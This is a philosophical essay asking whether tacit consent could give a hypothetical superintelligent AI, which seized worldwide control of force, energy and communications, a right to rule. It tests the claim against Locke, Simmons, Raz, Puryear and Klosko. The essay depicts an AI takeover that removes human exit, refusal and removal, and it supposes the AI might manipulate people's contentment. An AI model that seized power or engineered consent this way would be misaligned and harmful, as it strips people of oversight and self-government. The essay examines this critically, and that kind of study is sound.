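# Tacit consent to rule by a superintelligent AI that no one can leave or resist

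## The claim to be judged and the case used to test it

Tacit consent is real consent that a person gives by conduct or silence instead of words. Political philosophers have long used the idea to explain how a government could have a right to be obeyed by people who never expressly agreed to obey it. Plato's *Crito* contains an early version of the argument. After an Athenian jury condemned Socrates to death in 399 BCE, his friends arranged an escape, but he stayed. One of his reasons, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* (2007) recounts, was that he had made an agreement with the laws of Athens by living there for so long.

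Someone could one day make the same argument for rule over everyone by a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every kind of thinking, planning and persuasion. Its defenders would point out that people live under its laws, use what it provides and do as it requires, and would conclude that these people have agreed to its rule. The argument moves from an observable fact, that people are getting on with their lives, to a moral conclusion about who may rule them.

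Serious writers make claims of this kind about ordinary states. The political theorist Peter Steinberger counts calling the fire department, sending children to a public school and using a public library as active participation in state institutions, which he takes to be a form of consent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most people who believe they have a duty to obey the law probably think it rests on their consent. Political philosophers are much more doubtful that it does.

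### The governor

The case used to test the claim is invented, including its figures. Without asking anyone, an AI called "the governor" took control of force, energy, production and communications worldwide. Ten years later, 98% of people obey its laws, 85% use its services, 70% vote in its advisory ballots and 80% tell pollsters they approve of it. No one can leave its reach, safely refuse it or remove it.

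People who discuss rule by AI often imagine it beginning more gently. In Astral Codex Ten's *Against Against Handover*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines a constitutional amendment that lets an AI run for president against four human politicians, and he asks whether you would vote for it if it were wiser and more honest than all of them. OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, a lecture that gives its author's own views, describes a slower route: companies find that human managers only hold them back, competition pushes the managers to give up control, and human primacy ends without anyone choosing to end it. The governor took over without standing for election or waiting for people to give up control. If people have consented to its rule, they must have done so through the way they have lived under it in the ten years since.

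The four invented figures do not show how far the four groups overlap, though they look like overwhelming support. The share of people who do all four things could be anywhere from 33% to 70%. It would be 33% if the 2% who disobey, the 15% who use no services, the 30% who do not vote and the 20% who do not tell pollsters that they approve were all different people, since they would then add up to 67%. At least 18% of people obey the governor without telling pollsters that they approve of it.

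The overlap matters because one person's consent does not bind anyone else. Theorists usually treat the duty to obey the law as general, meaning that everyone living in a jurisdiction has it. Critics of consent theory typically accept that consent can create duties, but object that too few people have ever given it. So even if all of the 80% who approve had also consented, the governor's defenders would still have to explain what binds the other 20%.

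### What consent is supposed to change

Consent is a voluntary act by which a person knowingly gives someone else a new right or takes on a new duty. For example, a stranger who rides off on your bicycle without your consent has stolen it, but if you agreed to lend it to him until Friday, he does nothing wrong by taking it, and you have a duty to let him keep it until then.

In politics, consent is supposed to give a ruler legitimacy and its subjects a political obligation. Legitimacy is a moral right to rule, as distinct from the power to rule or the quality of the results. Political obligation is a moral duty to obey a government because it is one's government. The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff combined the two when he defined authority as "the right to command, and correlatively, the right to be obeyed". The governor already has all the power it could need, so its defenders appeal to consent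 to establish its right to rule.

Political obligation is narrower than having a good reason to obey. If the governor forbids people to dump poison in rivers, they ought not to do it anyway, whoever forbids it. Suppose the governor also orders everyone to file a travel plan each Monday and cuts off the electricity of those who don't. The penalty gives people a prudent reason to comply, but not a moral duty. The claim of consent has to establish that people ought to file the plan because the governor ordered it, even if they think the order is pointless and would never be caught. Philosophers call such a duty content-independent because it comes from the standing of whoever gives the order, not the order's merits. Few theorists think this duty is absolute, and a sufficiently bad order could still outweigh it.

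Legitimacy is also easy to confuse with expertise and with public approval. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) borrows the philosopher David Estlund's term "expert/boss fallacy" for the step from knowing better to having the right to command. A doctor may know exactly what you should eat and still have no right to make you eat it. Many writers also use the word "legitimacy" for a fact about public opinion. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), for example, is concerned with whether publics recognise the authority of AI systems as rightful. By that standard, a governor with, say, 80% approval might count as fairly legitimate. Consent is meant to answer a separate question, which is whether the public is right to recognise that authority.

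### Four things that can look alike

We need to distinguish consent from two kinds of behaviour that resemble it. Suppose a woman has an empty driveway and her neighbour has a car.

- **Express consent** is consent given in words or by a recognised formal sign. The neighbour asks whether he may park in her drive this month, and she says yes.
- **Tacit consent** is just as real, but conduct or silence takes the place of the words. He tells her that he will start parking there on Monday unless she would rather he didn't. On Monday she moves her bins to make room.
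- **Acquiescence** is putting up with something without objecting, whether or not one consents to it. He starts parking there without a word. She dislikes it, decides that it is not worth a quarrel and lets it go on. He has gained no right to the space, and if she objects next month she breaks no agreement.
- **Compliance** is doing what someone requires, for whatever reason. He tells her to keep her own car off the drive or he will smash its windows, and she keeps it off.

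In all four cases, someone watching from across the street would see his car in her drive and nobody complaining. The governor's defenders are in that watcher's position. Their figure of 98% obedience measures compliance, which is compatible with everything else on the list, since people who have freely agreed to a rule usually keep it too. Nobody gave express consent, because the governor never asked for it. Answers to pollsters don't count as express consent, because a person can approve of how a ruler behaves without granting it anything. The claim therefore depends on tacit consent.

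### Exit, refusal and removal

The woman with the driveway could have said no on the Sunday. It is harder to settle whether people under a government could have said no, partly because there are several ways to do it. Exit means leaving the ruler's reach for a place where one can live acceptably. Refusal means staying but rejecting the ruler's authority, without ruinous consequences. Removal means replacing the ruler or shutting it down, which the governed can do only by acting together.

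A proposal by the philosopher Harry Beran helps to distinguish exit from refusal. Beran wanted states to ask their members openly whether they accept a duty to obey. Those who declined could leave the state, secede from it with like-minded people, or move to a territory that the state reserved for dissenters. The first option is exit. The dissenters' territory allows refusal, and so in a way does secession, where a whole group refuses at once and keeps its land. None of these options would remove the government, which would go on ruling everyone else.

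Ordinary states vary widely in which of the three they leave open. The table shows the usual pattern, with the invented governor in the last row.

| Ruler | Exit | Refusal | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | Open to people whom another country will admit | Mostly closed, with exceptions such as conscientious objection to military service | Open at elections |
| Dictatorship that allows emigration | Open to people whom another country will admit | Closed | Closed in law, though strikes, mutinies and revolts sometimes succeed |
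| Dictatorship that forbids emigration | Closed in law, though some people escape | Closed | Closed in law, though strikes, mutinies and revolts sometimes succeed |
| The governor | Closed | Closed | Closed |

The refusal column poses a problem for nearly everyone, because a democracy does not let residents opt out of its criminal law or taxes. A rule that consent always requires a safe way to refuse would therefore count against ordinary governments as well as the governor. Some philosophers accept that result and hold that only the few people who have expressly committed themselves, perhaps by an oath of citizenship, have anything like a general duty to obey. Anyone who wants to say that citizens of a democracy have tacitly consented and the governor's subjects have not will need to rely on exit, removal, or a difference in how much people lose by refusing.

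The dictatorship that forbids emigration comes closest to the governor, but its subjects still have somewhere to escape to, and the dictator still depends on other people. Alexander's essay explains that would-be tyrants in a democracy fail because they need workers to run the economy and soldiers to fight for them, and those who believe in democratic rule can turn on them. Dictators need workers and soldiers too, which is why some fall to a general strike or a mutiny. Once AI does the work and the fighting, the governor controls production and force directly, so its subjects can't stop it by withdrawing their labour or winning over an army. Its control is also worldwide, so they have nowhere to escape to.

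### Where things stand in late 2026

No AI governs a people. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) points out that AI agents, which are programs that pursue goals with little supervision, can already draft legislation, interpret contracts and write something like a judicial opinion. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* says that AI "already governs", but it uses the verb loosely. The companies trying to build superintelligence, however, now argue in public about who should be in charge once it exists. On 25 November, Mills (2026) reported on the dispute for the news site Axios in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. According to Yeni Şafak's summary, *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, some employees of the AI company Anthropic had come to believe that humans will, and should, hand over authority to such systems. Anthropic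 disputed the report. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it absurd to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will, and Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes him as saying that AI should stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes". Five days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In academic work, Rost asks whether a superintelligence could hold legitimate authority even with a narrow mandate that people could revoke, a far milder arrangement than the governor's.

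### The order of the tests

The tests for a claim of tacit consent should be applied in order, because failing an early one can make the later ones unnecessary. The first step is to identify the act that supposedly constitutes consent. John Locke, writing in 1690, thought that being within a government's territory could be enough, though he denied that submitting to a conqueror was. The act must also signify agreement, and people may live somewhere, vote or obey for reasons unrelated to agreement.

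An act that does signify agreement must also be free. That depends partly on whether people could have left. David Hume made this point by comparing a native-born subject to a passenger carried aboard a ship asleep. It also depends on whether people could have stayed and refused. Courts have long had to decide when pressure undermines an agreement, so the law of duress (illegitimate pressure that leaves a person no reasonable alternative to agreeing) is the obvious place to look for an answer. A governor that threatens no one, but on which everyone depends for food and power, is a harder case than one that issues threats.

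Approval comes next, because the governor's defenders may say that 80% support in the polls (an invented figure) makes up for any lack of choice. If the claim fails there too, people might still have a duty to obey that doesn't depend on consent, based on fairness to others who obey or a duty to support just institutions, for example. The last question is what would have to change about the governor, or about the position of the people under it, before they could consent to its rule.

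## Locke on what counts as tacit consent and when force rules it out

In separate chapters of his *Second Treatise of Government* (1690), the English philosopher John Locke argued that being in a government's territory can amount to consent and that submitting to a conqueror does not. Everyone is in the AI governor's territory, so the first claim strongly favors its defenders. But the governor also looks much like a conqueror, so whether Locke helps them depends on how the two chapters fit together.

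### Landowners, lodgers and travellers

Locke reasoned that because people are by nature free and equal, only their own consent can put them under a government. Parents can't consent for their children. In section 118 Locke writes that a child "is born a subject of no country or government" and may choose one on growing up. His theory therefore needs consent from every adult in every generation, but hardly anyone gives it in words. Mack (2022) observes in *The Obligation to Obey Legislation and Its Radical Limits* that the typical subject of William and Mary, whose government Locke defended, never saw or signed a contract.

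Locke's solution was tacit consent, which in section 119 he says a person gives by possessing or enjoying any part of a government's territory. His examples range from inheriting land to lodging for a week to "barely travelling freely on the highway", and finally to simply being inside the borders. Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, points out that this is a strong claim. Nearly any act can express consent in the right circumstances, as moving the bins did for the woman with the driveway, but Locke claims that these acts always give consent, whatever the person intends by them.

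His reason, in section 120, is that when people first joined a commonwealth, they put their land under its jurisdiction along with themselves, and the land stays there for as long as the commonwealth lasts. Whoever later inherits, buys or gets permission to use the land takes it on that condition. Russell (1986), in *Locke on Express and Tacit Consent*, treats landowning as Locke's central case of tacit consent, and thinks Locke wanted to stop owners from seceding with their land. Locke wavered about heirs. Russell finds that in sections 116 and 117 a son has to become a full member of society to inherit his father's land, which takes express consent, while in sections 120 and 121 tacit consent is enough.

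Tacit consent is also easy to end. In section 121 Locke writes that the obligation "begins and ends with the enjoyment" of the land. An owner who has consented only tacitly may sell his land and join another commonwealth, or found a new one with others in any unoccupied part of the world. Someone who has consented expressly remains a subject for life, unless the government collapses or publicly casts him out.

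Locke holds that tacit consent doesn't make anyone a member of a society and that only an express promise can. In section 122 he describes foreigners who spend their whole lives under a government, quietly obeying its laws and enjoying its protection, and who remain foreigners. They owe it obedience while they are there, much as a long-staying guest has to follow the rules of the house.

If Locke's account applies unchanged to the governor, all its subjects would be in the position of resident foreigners, because nobody has made it an express promise. It would be ruling a commonwealth with no members. Locke's lodger can end his obligation by moving on, but the governor's territory is the whole world, so nobody can leave it. An obligation that Locke meant to be temporary would therefore last a lifetime, though he thought only an express promise could bind someone for life.

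Locke knew that leaving depends on having somewhere to go. To show that people are not born subjects, he pointed in section 115 to all those who had left the governments they were born under and set up new ones elsewhere. Small commonwealths kept multiplying, he added, "as long as there was room enough", until the stronger swallowed the weaker. If people had not been free to separate, there would have been "only one universal monarchy", which he took to be obviously false as history. The governor is a universal monarchy, so people have nowhere to set up a new government. Even in Locke's day there was less room than he supposed, because he regarded the land on which Native Americans hunted as vacant, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke's Political Philosophy*.

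### What a conqueror cannot get by force

Locke opens the chapter on conquest in the *Second Treatise of Government* by complaining that many people have "mistaken the force of arms for the consent of the people" (section 175). He thought that conquest may make way for a new government, but can no more establish one than demolishing a house builds another in its place.

In section 176 Locke imagines a robber who breaks into a man's house, holds a dagger to his throat and makes him seal deeds handing over his estate. The robber does not become the owner. An unjust conqueror likewise gains no title to rule, and having more followers only makes the offence worse. Locke also considers a victim who has no means of getting justice and so has "nothing left but patience". He keeps his right, and his son or grandson may take up the claim. The governor's subjects have no remedy either. If they acquiesce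 in its rule because they can do nothing else, then on Locke's account ten years of acquiescence would not give it a right to rule them.

Locke argues in section 186 that a conqueror gains no right to rule from terms he forced the defeated to accept. A conqueror who appeals to their consent admits that he needs it, and promises "extorted by force, without right" "bind not at all". Similarly, a man who hands his purse to a thief at gunpoint still owns it, even though he handed it over himself. Locke disagreed here with Thomas Hobbes, who thought that a promise made in fear could bind.

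Locke is ruling out consent that someone obtains by force he had no right to use. The qualification "without right" is important because lawful governments use force too, and Locke doesn't think the existence of a police force cancels everyone's consent.

In the invented case, the governor took control without asking, perhaps without hurting anyone. On Locke's account, a bloodless takeover would not help the governor if it now uses force, without right, to keep what it took. In section 181, he compares an intruder who breaks into a house and throws the owner out with one who gets in peaceably and then keeps the owner out by force. Locke thinks the two do in effect the same thing, provided there is no judge to whom intruder and owner must both answer.

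Locke gives even a just conqueror power only over the people who took part in the unjust violence, and none over bystanders or children. An AI that took over to prevent a nuclear war might have been right to disarm those who were about to start it. But even if its takeover was justified, on Locke's principles it would have gained no right to rule everyone else.

Locke then turns to people who grow up under a conqueror. In section 189 he writes that the conqueror can have power over them only by their own consent, "whatever he may drive them to say or do". He has no lawful authority "whilst force, and not choice, compels them to submission". This raises the question of how an observer could ever tell that a conquered people had chosen their ruler. Locke's answer, in section 192, is that they "can never be supposed" to have consented until certain conditions hold:

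- They are fully at liberty to choose their government and governors, or they at least have standing laws to which they or their representatives have freely consented.
- They also have property that nobody can take from them without their consent.

The governor fails on both counts. Its subjects can't replace it, and its ballots are advisory, so the 70% who vote (an invented figure) can comment on the laws but not enact them. It controls energy and production everywhere, so people keep what they own only as long as it lets them.

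Neither condition depends on how the ruler came to power, so a government that began in conquest could still become lawful if its subjects later consented freely. The governor's seizure of power therefore does not permanently rule out consent. The obstacle is that in ten years the governor has not put its subjects in a position to choose.

### Whether conquered people consent by staying where they are

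In section 119, Locke seems to count farming, lodging and travelling in a territory as consent to its government. Conquered people go on doing these things too, because they have to live somewhere. Mack objects that if being in a territory is enough, then every government that has ever existed has had the consent of everyone within it, yet Locke himself held that many governments lack their subjects' consent and therefore lack authority.

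On this reading, which makes mere presence sufficient everywhere, everyone consents to the governor, including the 2% who disobey its laws in the invented figures. Everyone also consented on the first morning, before most of them had heard what had happened. The governor's defenders wouldn't need their polls or ballots to show consent, but any ruler in control of a territory would pass the same test.

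Other readers have tried to connect tacit consent to lawful government, and they disagree about how. *Obligation and Consent* (Pitkin 1966) argues that the duty to obey depends on the character of the government, so people are bound to obey a just government, even without any actual act of consent, but not a tyrannical one. According to Simmons, Pitkin reads Locke as saying that people tacitly consent only to the terms of the original contract, and that natural law determines what those terms can be. A tyrant breaks those terms, so on this reading living under a tyrant does not count as consent.

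Simmons thinks Pitkin gives up too much. Suppose a man makes his friend two promises, one to help him commit a murder and the other to give him half a year's income. Both are real promises, but only the second binds. It binds because he promised, and the moral permissibility of giving money away only removes an obstacle to its binding. Simmons applies the same idea to residence. In his view, Locke thought that people consent by living under any government, good or bad, but that their consent binds them only to good ones, since nobody can give another person arbitrary power over himself. He concedes that in section 119 Locke writes as if consent were always enough to bind, and suggests that Locke either had good governments in mind or was careless.

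Pitkin and Simmons both conclude that living under a tyrant creates no duty to obey him, but only Pitkin denies that living there counts as consent. On Simmons's reading, the AI's defenders could truthfully say that everyone had consented to its rule, but this would not show that anyone had a duty to obey it.

Anyone who claims that people tacitly consent to the AI's rule would then have to show that it is the kind of ruler people can bind themselves to by consent. Good behaviour may not be enough. Layman (2016), in *Two Concepts of Consent in Locke's Political Theory*, argues that freedom for Locke includes not depending on anyone's arbitrary will. Locke would count an absolute monarch's subjects as unfree even if the monarch passed mild laws and largely left them alone. The AI might also rule very mildly, but nothing outside it would make it continue to do so.

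According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Dunn argued in 1967 that modern readers hold Locke to a stricter idea of consent than Locke had, and that for Locke it was enough if people were "not unwilling". This interpretation makes lawful government less central, because it lowers the standard for consent itself. The text gives it some support. Layman quotes Locke's account of early families in which the father gradually became king by the children's "tacit, and scarce avoidable consent", and in section 110 Locke describes people who acquiesced in a ruler until time seemed to have settled his right. Simmons replies, according to the encyclopedia, that Dunn overlooks the passages where Locke treats consent as a deliberate choice, and that Dunn's reading makes Locke consistent but unconvincing.

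The governor's defenders would probably like Dunn's version best, since the 80% who tell pollsters they approve (again, an invented figure) seem not unwilling. But the acquiescence still has to be voluntary. In section 176, Locke says the conquered are entitled to recover a legislature that the majority would approve and "freely acquiesce in". At the end of section 112, he also limits his account of early kings to peaceful beginnings of government and says he will treat conquest separately.

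The 80% also could not bind the other 20%. In sections 95 to 97, Locke allows a majority to decide for everyone only after each individual has agreed to join the community. The governor's subjects never agreed with one another to form a community under its rule.

### Which reading the text supports

Locke's text fits better with the view that tacit consent presupposes a lawful government. Taken alone, section 119 supports the mere-presence reading, because Locke writes there of "any government" and makes no exception for bad ones. But in section 120 he explains that being on the land should count as consent because its owners freely placed it under that government. The owners of conquered land made no such agreement, so Locke has given no reason to treat traveling on its roads as consent to anything.

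In section 122, Locke also limits the duty to obey that comes merely from being in a territory to people who are there while "not being in a state of war". He may have been thinking of enemy soldiers. But he holds in section 176 that an aggressor who invades other people's rights puts himself into a state of war with them, and it would be odd if they then owed him the obedience that a peaceful visitor owes.

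Sections 191 and 192 are the best evidence against reading Locke as saying that mere presence in a country counts as consent. Someone who disclaims the lawful government of his country, if his ancestors consented to it, must also give up the land he inherited under it. But if a conqueror imposed the government, the descendants of the conquered may keep their ancestors' land without having consented. Locke's example is the Greek Christians. By 1690, most of them had been under Turkish rule for more than two centuries, farming the land and using the roads. Their presence would count as consent on that reading, yet Locke thought nobody could doubt that they were entitled to throw off Turkish rule.

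It is less clear which version of the lawful-government reading is right. Section 186 leaves room for Simmons's view, because Locke asks there whether forced promises "can be thought consent" and how far they bind, but answers only the second question. But when he writes in section 192 that a conquered people can never be supposed to have consented, he seems to deny that they have consented at all, which is closer to Pitkin's view.

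The same section is a problem for Pitkin's version, in which only the quality of the government counts. Locke says the conquered keep their right to shake off the government until their rulers give them one that they "willingly and of choice consent to", and he makes no exception for conquerors who rule well. In Pitkin's version, a conqueror could earn obedience by ruling justly, without asking anyone, and so could the governor.

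Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, suggests a more convincing way to join the two chapters. He treats tacit consent as a reasonable presumption that someone has actually consented, which evidence can rebut. This fits Locke's wording, since Locke asks when a person shall be "looked on to have consented" (section 119) and when a people can be supposed to have done so (section 192). An observer may reasonably presume that a man quietly farming his land accepts the government's authority if people founded that government freely and can still change it. The observer has no basis for that presumption when a conqueror holds the country by force, because the man would be farming the land whether or not he accepted the conqueror's authority.

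Under Locke's conditions, the subjects' presence in the governor's territory is no evidence that they consent to its rule, and another ten years there wouldn't change that. Some of the 80% might choose the governor if they could, but the conditions concern what people are free to do, and these people haven't been free to choose.

### Whether consent does any work under a lawful government

Connecting tacit consent to lawful government answers one of Mack's objections to Locke but exposes Locke to another. Mack imagines that Abe invites Bea to his house for the evening and she surprises him by taking off all her clothes. He tells her she must put them back on if she wants to stay. Bea has to dress or leave because the house belongs to Abe and he may set the conditions for being in it, whether or not she consents to his having that authority.

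Mack thinks the same is true of a government. If it has rightful jurisdiction over a territory, it may require the people there to obey, and those who stay must do so whether or not they have consented. He adds that Locke then lets the founders' agreement bind their descendants, even though he insists in section 118 that no one is bound by "any compact of his ancestors".

The governor's defenders face the same difficulty if they argue that people consent by living where it rules. If the governor had rightful jurisdiction over the world's territory, people would owe it obedience on that ground, whether or not they consented. On Locke's account it has no such jurisdiction, because the owners never placed their land under it. Locke gives no reason to count people's staying as consent without that jurisdiction, so their residence gives the governor no right in either case.

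## Whether residence, participation or obedience can signify consent

The governor's defenders could set aside Locke's claims about land and argue that what people do under the governor signifies agreement, as silence sometimes does. In an example Simmons first published in 1976, the chairman of a company's board announces at the end of a meeting that next week's meeting will be on Tuesday at eight instead of the usual Thursday, and that everyone must attend. He asks whether anyone objects, and nobody speaks. By staying silent, the members give him a right to move the meeting, which he did not have before, and take on a duty to come on Tuesday.

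### When silence counts as consent

Simmons thinks that silence counts as consent only under five conditions:

- People are aware that the situation calls for them to consent or object.
- They have a reasonable period in which to object, and they know how to do it.
- They know when that period ends.
- The way of objecting is reasonable and fairly easy.
- Objecting does not have extremely harmful consequences for them.

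The chairman's question meets all five conditions. It would not if he told objectors to show their dissent by cutting off an arm at the elbow. It would also fail in Simmons's other examples, where the board's traditions require objectors to perform a perfect back handspring, or where the chairman is also the local magistrate and dismisses and imprisons anyone who objects. Minor deterrents don't stop silence from counting as consent. A director who keeps quiet because the chairman makes her nervous, or because he might not give her a lift to the station afterwards, has still consented.

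Simmons is unsure whether a terrified director's silence is consent that fails to bind her or no consent at all. He prefers the second description, but on either one she has no obligation to the chairman.

Klosko (1991), in *Reformist Consent and Political Obligation*, singles out ignorance and coercion as conditions that stop a promise from binding, and Simmons's list guards against both. Its conditions about awareness, time and procedure protect people who don't know what is going on, while its condition about consequences protects those who know but are afraid to object. The governor can inform people with an announcement, but that alone doesn't make it safe for them to object.

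### Whether people have to mean to consent

Simmons holds that people can consent only intentionally, and he calls Locke's suggestion that they can consent unintentionally "a patent absurdity". By that standard, hardly anyone consents to the AI's rule by switching on a light, because few people intend that as consent.

The philosopher Joseph Raz required less for consent. *Joseph Raz’s criticisms of Simmons’ definition of consent* quotes his 1986 definition, under which a person consents by doing something, or by not doing it, while holding three beliefs: that her conduct will change someone else's rights or duties, that it will do so because she acts in that belief, and that observers will understand it that way. Raz's example is a park with a notice that everyone who enters must keep certain rules. A visitor who has read the notice and goes in to enjoy the park consents to the rules, because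 she knows that entering places her under those duties, even though taking them on is no part of her purpose.

Puryear (2019), in *Consent by Residence*, describes a similar notice outside a port terminal in Barbados, which warned that anyone who entered was consenting to a search. He went in because he wanted to reach Bridgetown, and he thinks the authorities would have been entitled to search him.

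Edward argues in *Unintentional Consent* that even Raz's conditions for consent are too demanding. He imagines a director who daydreams while the chairman announces the new meeting time. She has no beliefs about Tuesday's meeting, but her colleagues may fairly tell her that she agreed to it by not objecting, because she is responsible for not having listened. Edward adds that someone who accepts this could still make an exception for political obligation, if unknowingly becoming bound to a government is bad enough.

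The park and the terminal are good evidence that Simmons's requirement is too strict, but relaxing it doesn't currently help the governor's defenders. The visitor to the park has read a notice, and the daydreaming director missed an announcement that everyone else heard. The governor took over without asking anyone and has posted no notice since, so its subjects have no reason to believe they are giving it any rights. They also can't be at fault for missing an announcement, because there was none.

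### What an announcement could repair

Suppose the AI governor now announces in every language that, from the start of next year, anyone who stays in its territory, uses its services, votes in its advisory ballots or obeys its laws will thereby consent to its rule. It adds that people who do not consent must stop doing these things before then. The table shows what this announcement would and wouldn't achieve.

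| Act | What fails now | What the announcement repairs | What no announcement can repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying | People don't know that staying counts as consent, and have no set time or way to object | They know what staying means and when the deadline falls | The only way to object is to leave, and they have nowhere to go |
| Using services | People think they are only using a service | They know what using it means | Going without food or power costs too much |
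| Voting in advisory ballots | Voters think they are only giving advice | They know what voting means, and can object by not voting | Declining the governor's authority is unsafe |
| Obeying | People obey for many reasons and don't know that obedience counts as consent | They know what obeying means | The only way to object is to break the law |

The announcement would also change what it means not to do these things. At present, someone can skip an advisory ballot without declining the governor's authority. Once voting means accepting that authority, skipping the ballot means declining it, which nobody in the invented case can safely do. Announcing that an act counts as consent could therefore make it dangerous not to perform the act.

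The announcement also wouldn't turn the past ten years of conduct into consent. Simmons distinguishes signs of consent from acts that only imply it. A man who tells everyone that only an idiot would reject the governor would probably consent if it asked him, but he hasn't consented. A player who joins a baseball game may have a duty to accept the umpire's rulings without having agreed to, but that duty would come from something like fairness to the other players. Simmons thinks political theorists since Locke have repeatedly mistaken such acts for consent.

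Simmons argues that consent creates duties because it is an act, whatever attitude lies behind it. *A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation* suggests that a director may agree to the Tuesday meeting only because she is embarrassed to be the lone dissenter, and she still has to attend. Simmons uses this point to answer an old argument, which he traces to Hume, that residence could never be consent because spies and outlaws reside in countries whose governments they oppose. The governor's critics therefore can't treat the disobedience of 2% of its subjects (an invented figure) as proof that those subjects never consented, since they could have consented and then broken their word.

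### Staying in the governor's territory

In Plato's *Crito*, Socrates imagines the laws of Athens telling him that any Athenian who came of age and disliked the city could take his property and go wherever he liked. Simmons finds this more plausible than Locke's account of residence because the Athenians had a clear choice. After the governor's announcement, its subjects would face a similar choice but would have nowhere to go.

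Puryear offers the best recent defence of consent by residence. He thinks no announcement is necessary, because people ought to know already that staying is consent. Most educated adults understand that when they travel abroad they submit to the government there. He argues that it is a small step to see that they submit to their own government by remaining in their own country.

Puryear also denies that people have to intend to stay in order to consent by staying. He imagines a party where the host announces that anyone who stays past ten o'clock agrees to let him charge their credit card for the cleaning. A guest hears this, becomes absorbed in conversation and is still there at half past ten. She can't avoid paying by explaining that she had meant to leave earlier.

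Puryear then argues that staying can be voluntary even for people who could not have left. He borrows Locke's case of a man who wakes in a locked room with someone he has longed to see, and who stays willingly because he is glad to be there. Puryear thinks that most residents of a liberal democracy such as the United States are in a similar position, and guesses that fewer than 10% of Americans want to leave but can't. A defender of the governor could say that most of its subjects are equally content where they are.

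The argument about travellers is not enough to support Puryear's conclusion. A traveller can expect a government to enforce its laws without believing that she has given it the right to. She knows that the police will arrest her if she breaks the local law, but she would also know this if she entered territory occupied by an invading army.

The locked room example also does little to show that people consent to the governor's rule. Puryear claims only that residents willingly remain in their country, which he distinguishes from willingly accepting its government's authority. Where there are many countries, a preference for living in one of them may depend a little on how it is governed. The governor rules everywhere, so a woman who wants to stay in its territory may want only to be alive and near her family.

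Puryear defends consent by residence for liberal democracies, and his exceptions would probably exclude rule by a superintelligent AI that no one can leave or resist. He agrees that staying isn't voluntary when people stay only because they have no alternative, or when someone exploits their lack of one to make them do what they don't want to do. He also excludes people whose wish to stay results from manipulation that bypasses their reason. A superintelligence could persuade people far more effectively than any human propagandist, so it might have produced their contentment itself. Extending Puryear's defense to such a ruler would take a separate argument.

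Staying doesn't justify Davis's rebuttable presumption of consent here, any more than it does under a conqueror, although the presumption may seem more promising for the governor's defenders because they wouldn't have to prove what each person believed. People must also be able to rebut the presumption. In a democracy, a resident can publish a letter rejecting the government's authority, and normally nothing happens to her. Publishing such a letter would be unsafe for one of the governor's subjects because it would mean refusing the governor's authority.

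### Using its services and obeying its laws

A notice could produce real consent to the rules of an optional service. If the governor ran a chess website and told players that logging in meant accepting its rules against cheating, players who logged in would consent to those rules much as a visitor to Raz's park does. They would not be consenting to the governor's taxes or criminal law, which the notice didn't mention.

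Electricity and food are different because few people can give them up. Suppose 15% of people use none of the governor's services. That would show that some people can manage without them, but not how well they live or whether everyone else could do the same.

Need doesn't always invalidate consent, however. Klosko discusses Harry Beran's example of a patient who will die without treatment and promises to follow the hospital's rules in order to be admitted. Klosko agrees that the promise binds, but only because the hospital did not cause the illness. If the hospital's agent had infected him with a virus that only this hospital could cure, and the hospital would treat him only if he signed over half his income for life, his promise would be worthless.

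The governor is more like the hospital that spread the virus, because it made people depend on it for electricity by taking control of the supply. The comparison isn't exact, because Klosko's test is whether the party receiving the promise created the problem in order to get that promise, although he applies the test broadly. A governor that took over energy for another reason and only later asked for consent would be a less clear case than the hospital.

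Obedience is the weakest candidate of the four, since people obey for many reasons besides consent. If the governor announced that obedience meant consent, people could withhold their consent only by breaking the law. They would be like directors whose chairman imprisons objectors. They might also have to do wrong. To disobey a law against assault, for example, someone would have to attack somebody, which is not a reasonable way to object.

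### Voting in its ballots

Voting looks more promising because people can abstain, as 30% of the governor's subjects do (an invented figure). The political theorist John Plamenatz held that anyone who takes part in a free election consents to the authority of whoever wins. Simmons replies that the average voter does not intend to consent to anything. A vote may show approval, but approval creates no duties. The governor's ballots are an even weaker basis for consent because they elect no one and do not include the question of the governor's own authority. Voters only advise the governor on matters such as whether to lower a speed limit.

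People also vote to protect themselves. In the pamphlet reprinted in *“No Treason,” Annotated*, the nineteenth-century American abolitionist Lysander Spooner pointed out that governments tax people whether or not they vote. He thought that many people therefore vote to stop others from using their own money against them, and that such votes were very poor evidence of consent. A woman who uses an advisory ballot to ask the governor not to flood her valley is likewise defending herself.

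Ward argues in *Ballots as Signatures* that a vote can amount to consent in some societies but not others, depending on what people there understand by voting. Where it does, voters can avoid consenting only if they can signal that they mean something else. The governor's announcement might change what voting means, but people who wanted to advise the governor without accepting its authority would then need a safe way to say so.

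Applying for the right to vote is a better candidate for consent than casting a vote. Davis reads Locke's express consent as arising mainly from seeking to vote, and Klosko examines proposals that would make consent a condition of full citizenship. In ancient Athens, a young man applied at 17 to enrol as a citizen. The political theorist Michael Walzer suggested that people of 19 or 20 could choose between citizenship, with liability to conscription, and life as "resident aliens at home", with no political rights and a duty to fight only in an emergency. Klosko doesn't regard this choice as coercive. The vote exists only because there is a government, so people without a vote are no worse off in that respect than they would be with no government.

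The governor could adopt a similar scheme, with a registration form stating that whoever signs it accepts the governor's authority. Of the options so far, this comes closest to meeting Simmons's conditions. People would know what signing meant, they could decline by doing nothing, and losing an advisory vote would not be disastrous. Anyone with nothing to fear from declining could consent by signing. But in the invented case people do have something to fear, so the governor would also have to change how it treats those who decline.

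It might also find that far fewer than 70% signed. Klosko doubts that such schemes would attract enough people even in real states, where a vote can remove a government. When he wrote, about half of eligible Americans didn't vote in presidential elections, and he expected participation to fall further if voters had to take on duties in return.

### What happens to people who decline

Klosko raises a more serious objection about the people who turn the offer down. Walzer's resident aliens would still have to obey the law, pay taxes and defend the country against destruction. People who had explicitly refused to consent would therefore have duties that are among the most important political ones. Klosko concludes that the scheme leaves a choice between "benefits without obligations or obligations without consent".

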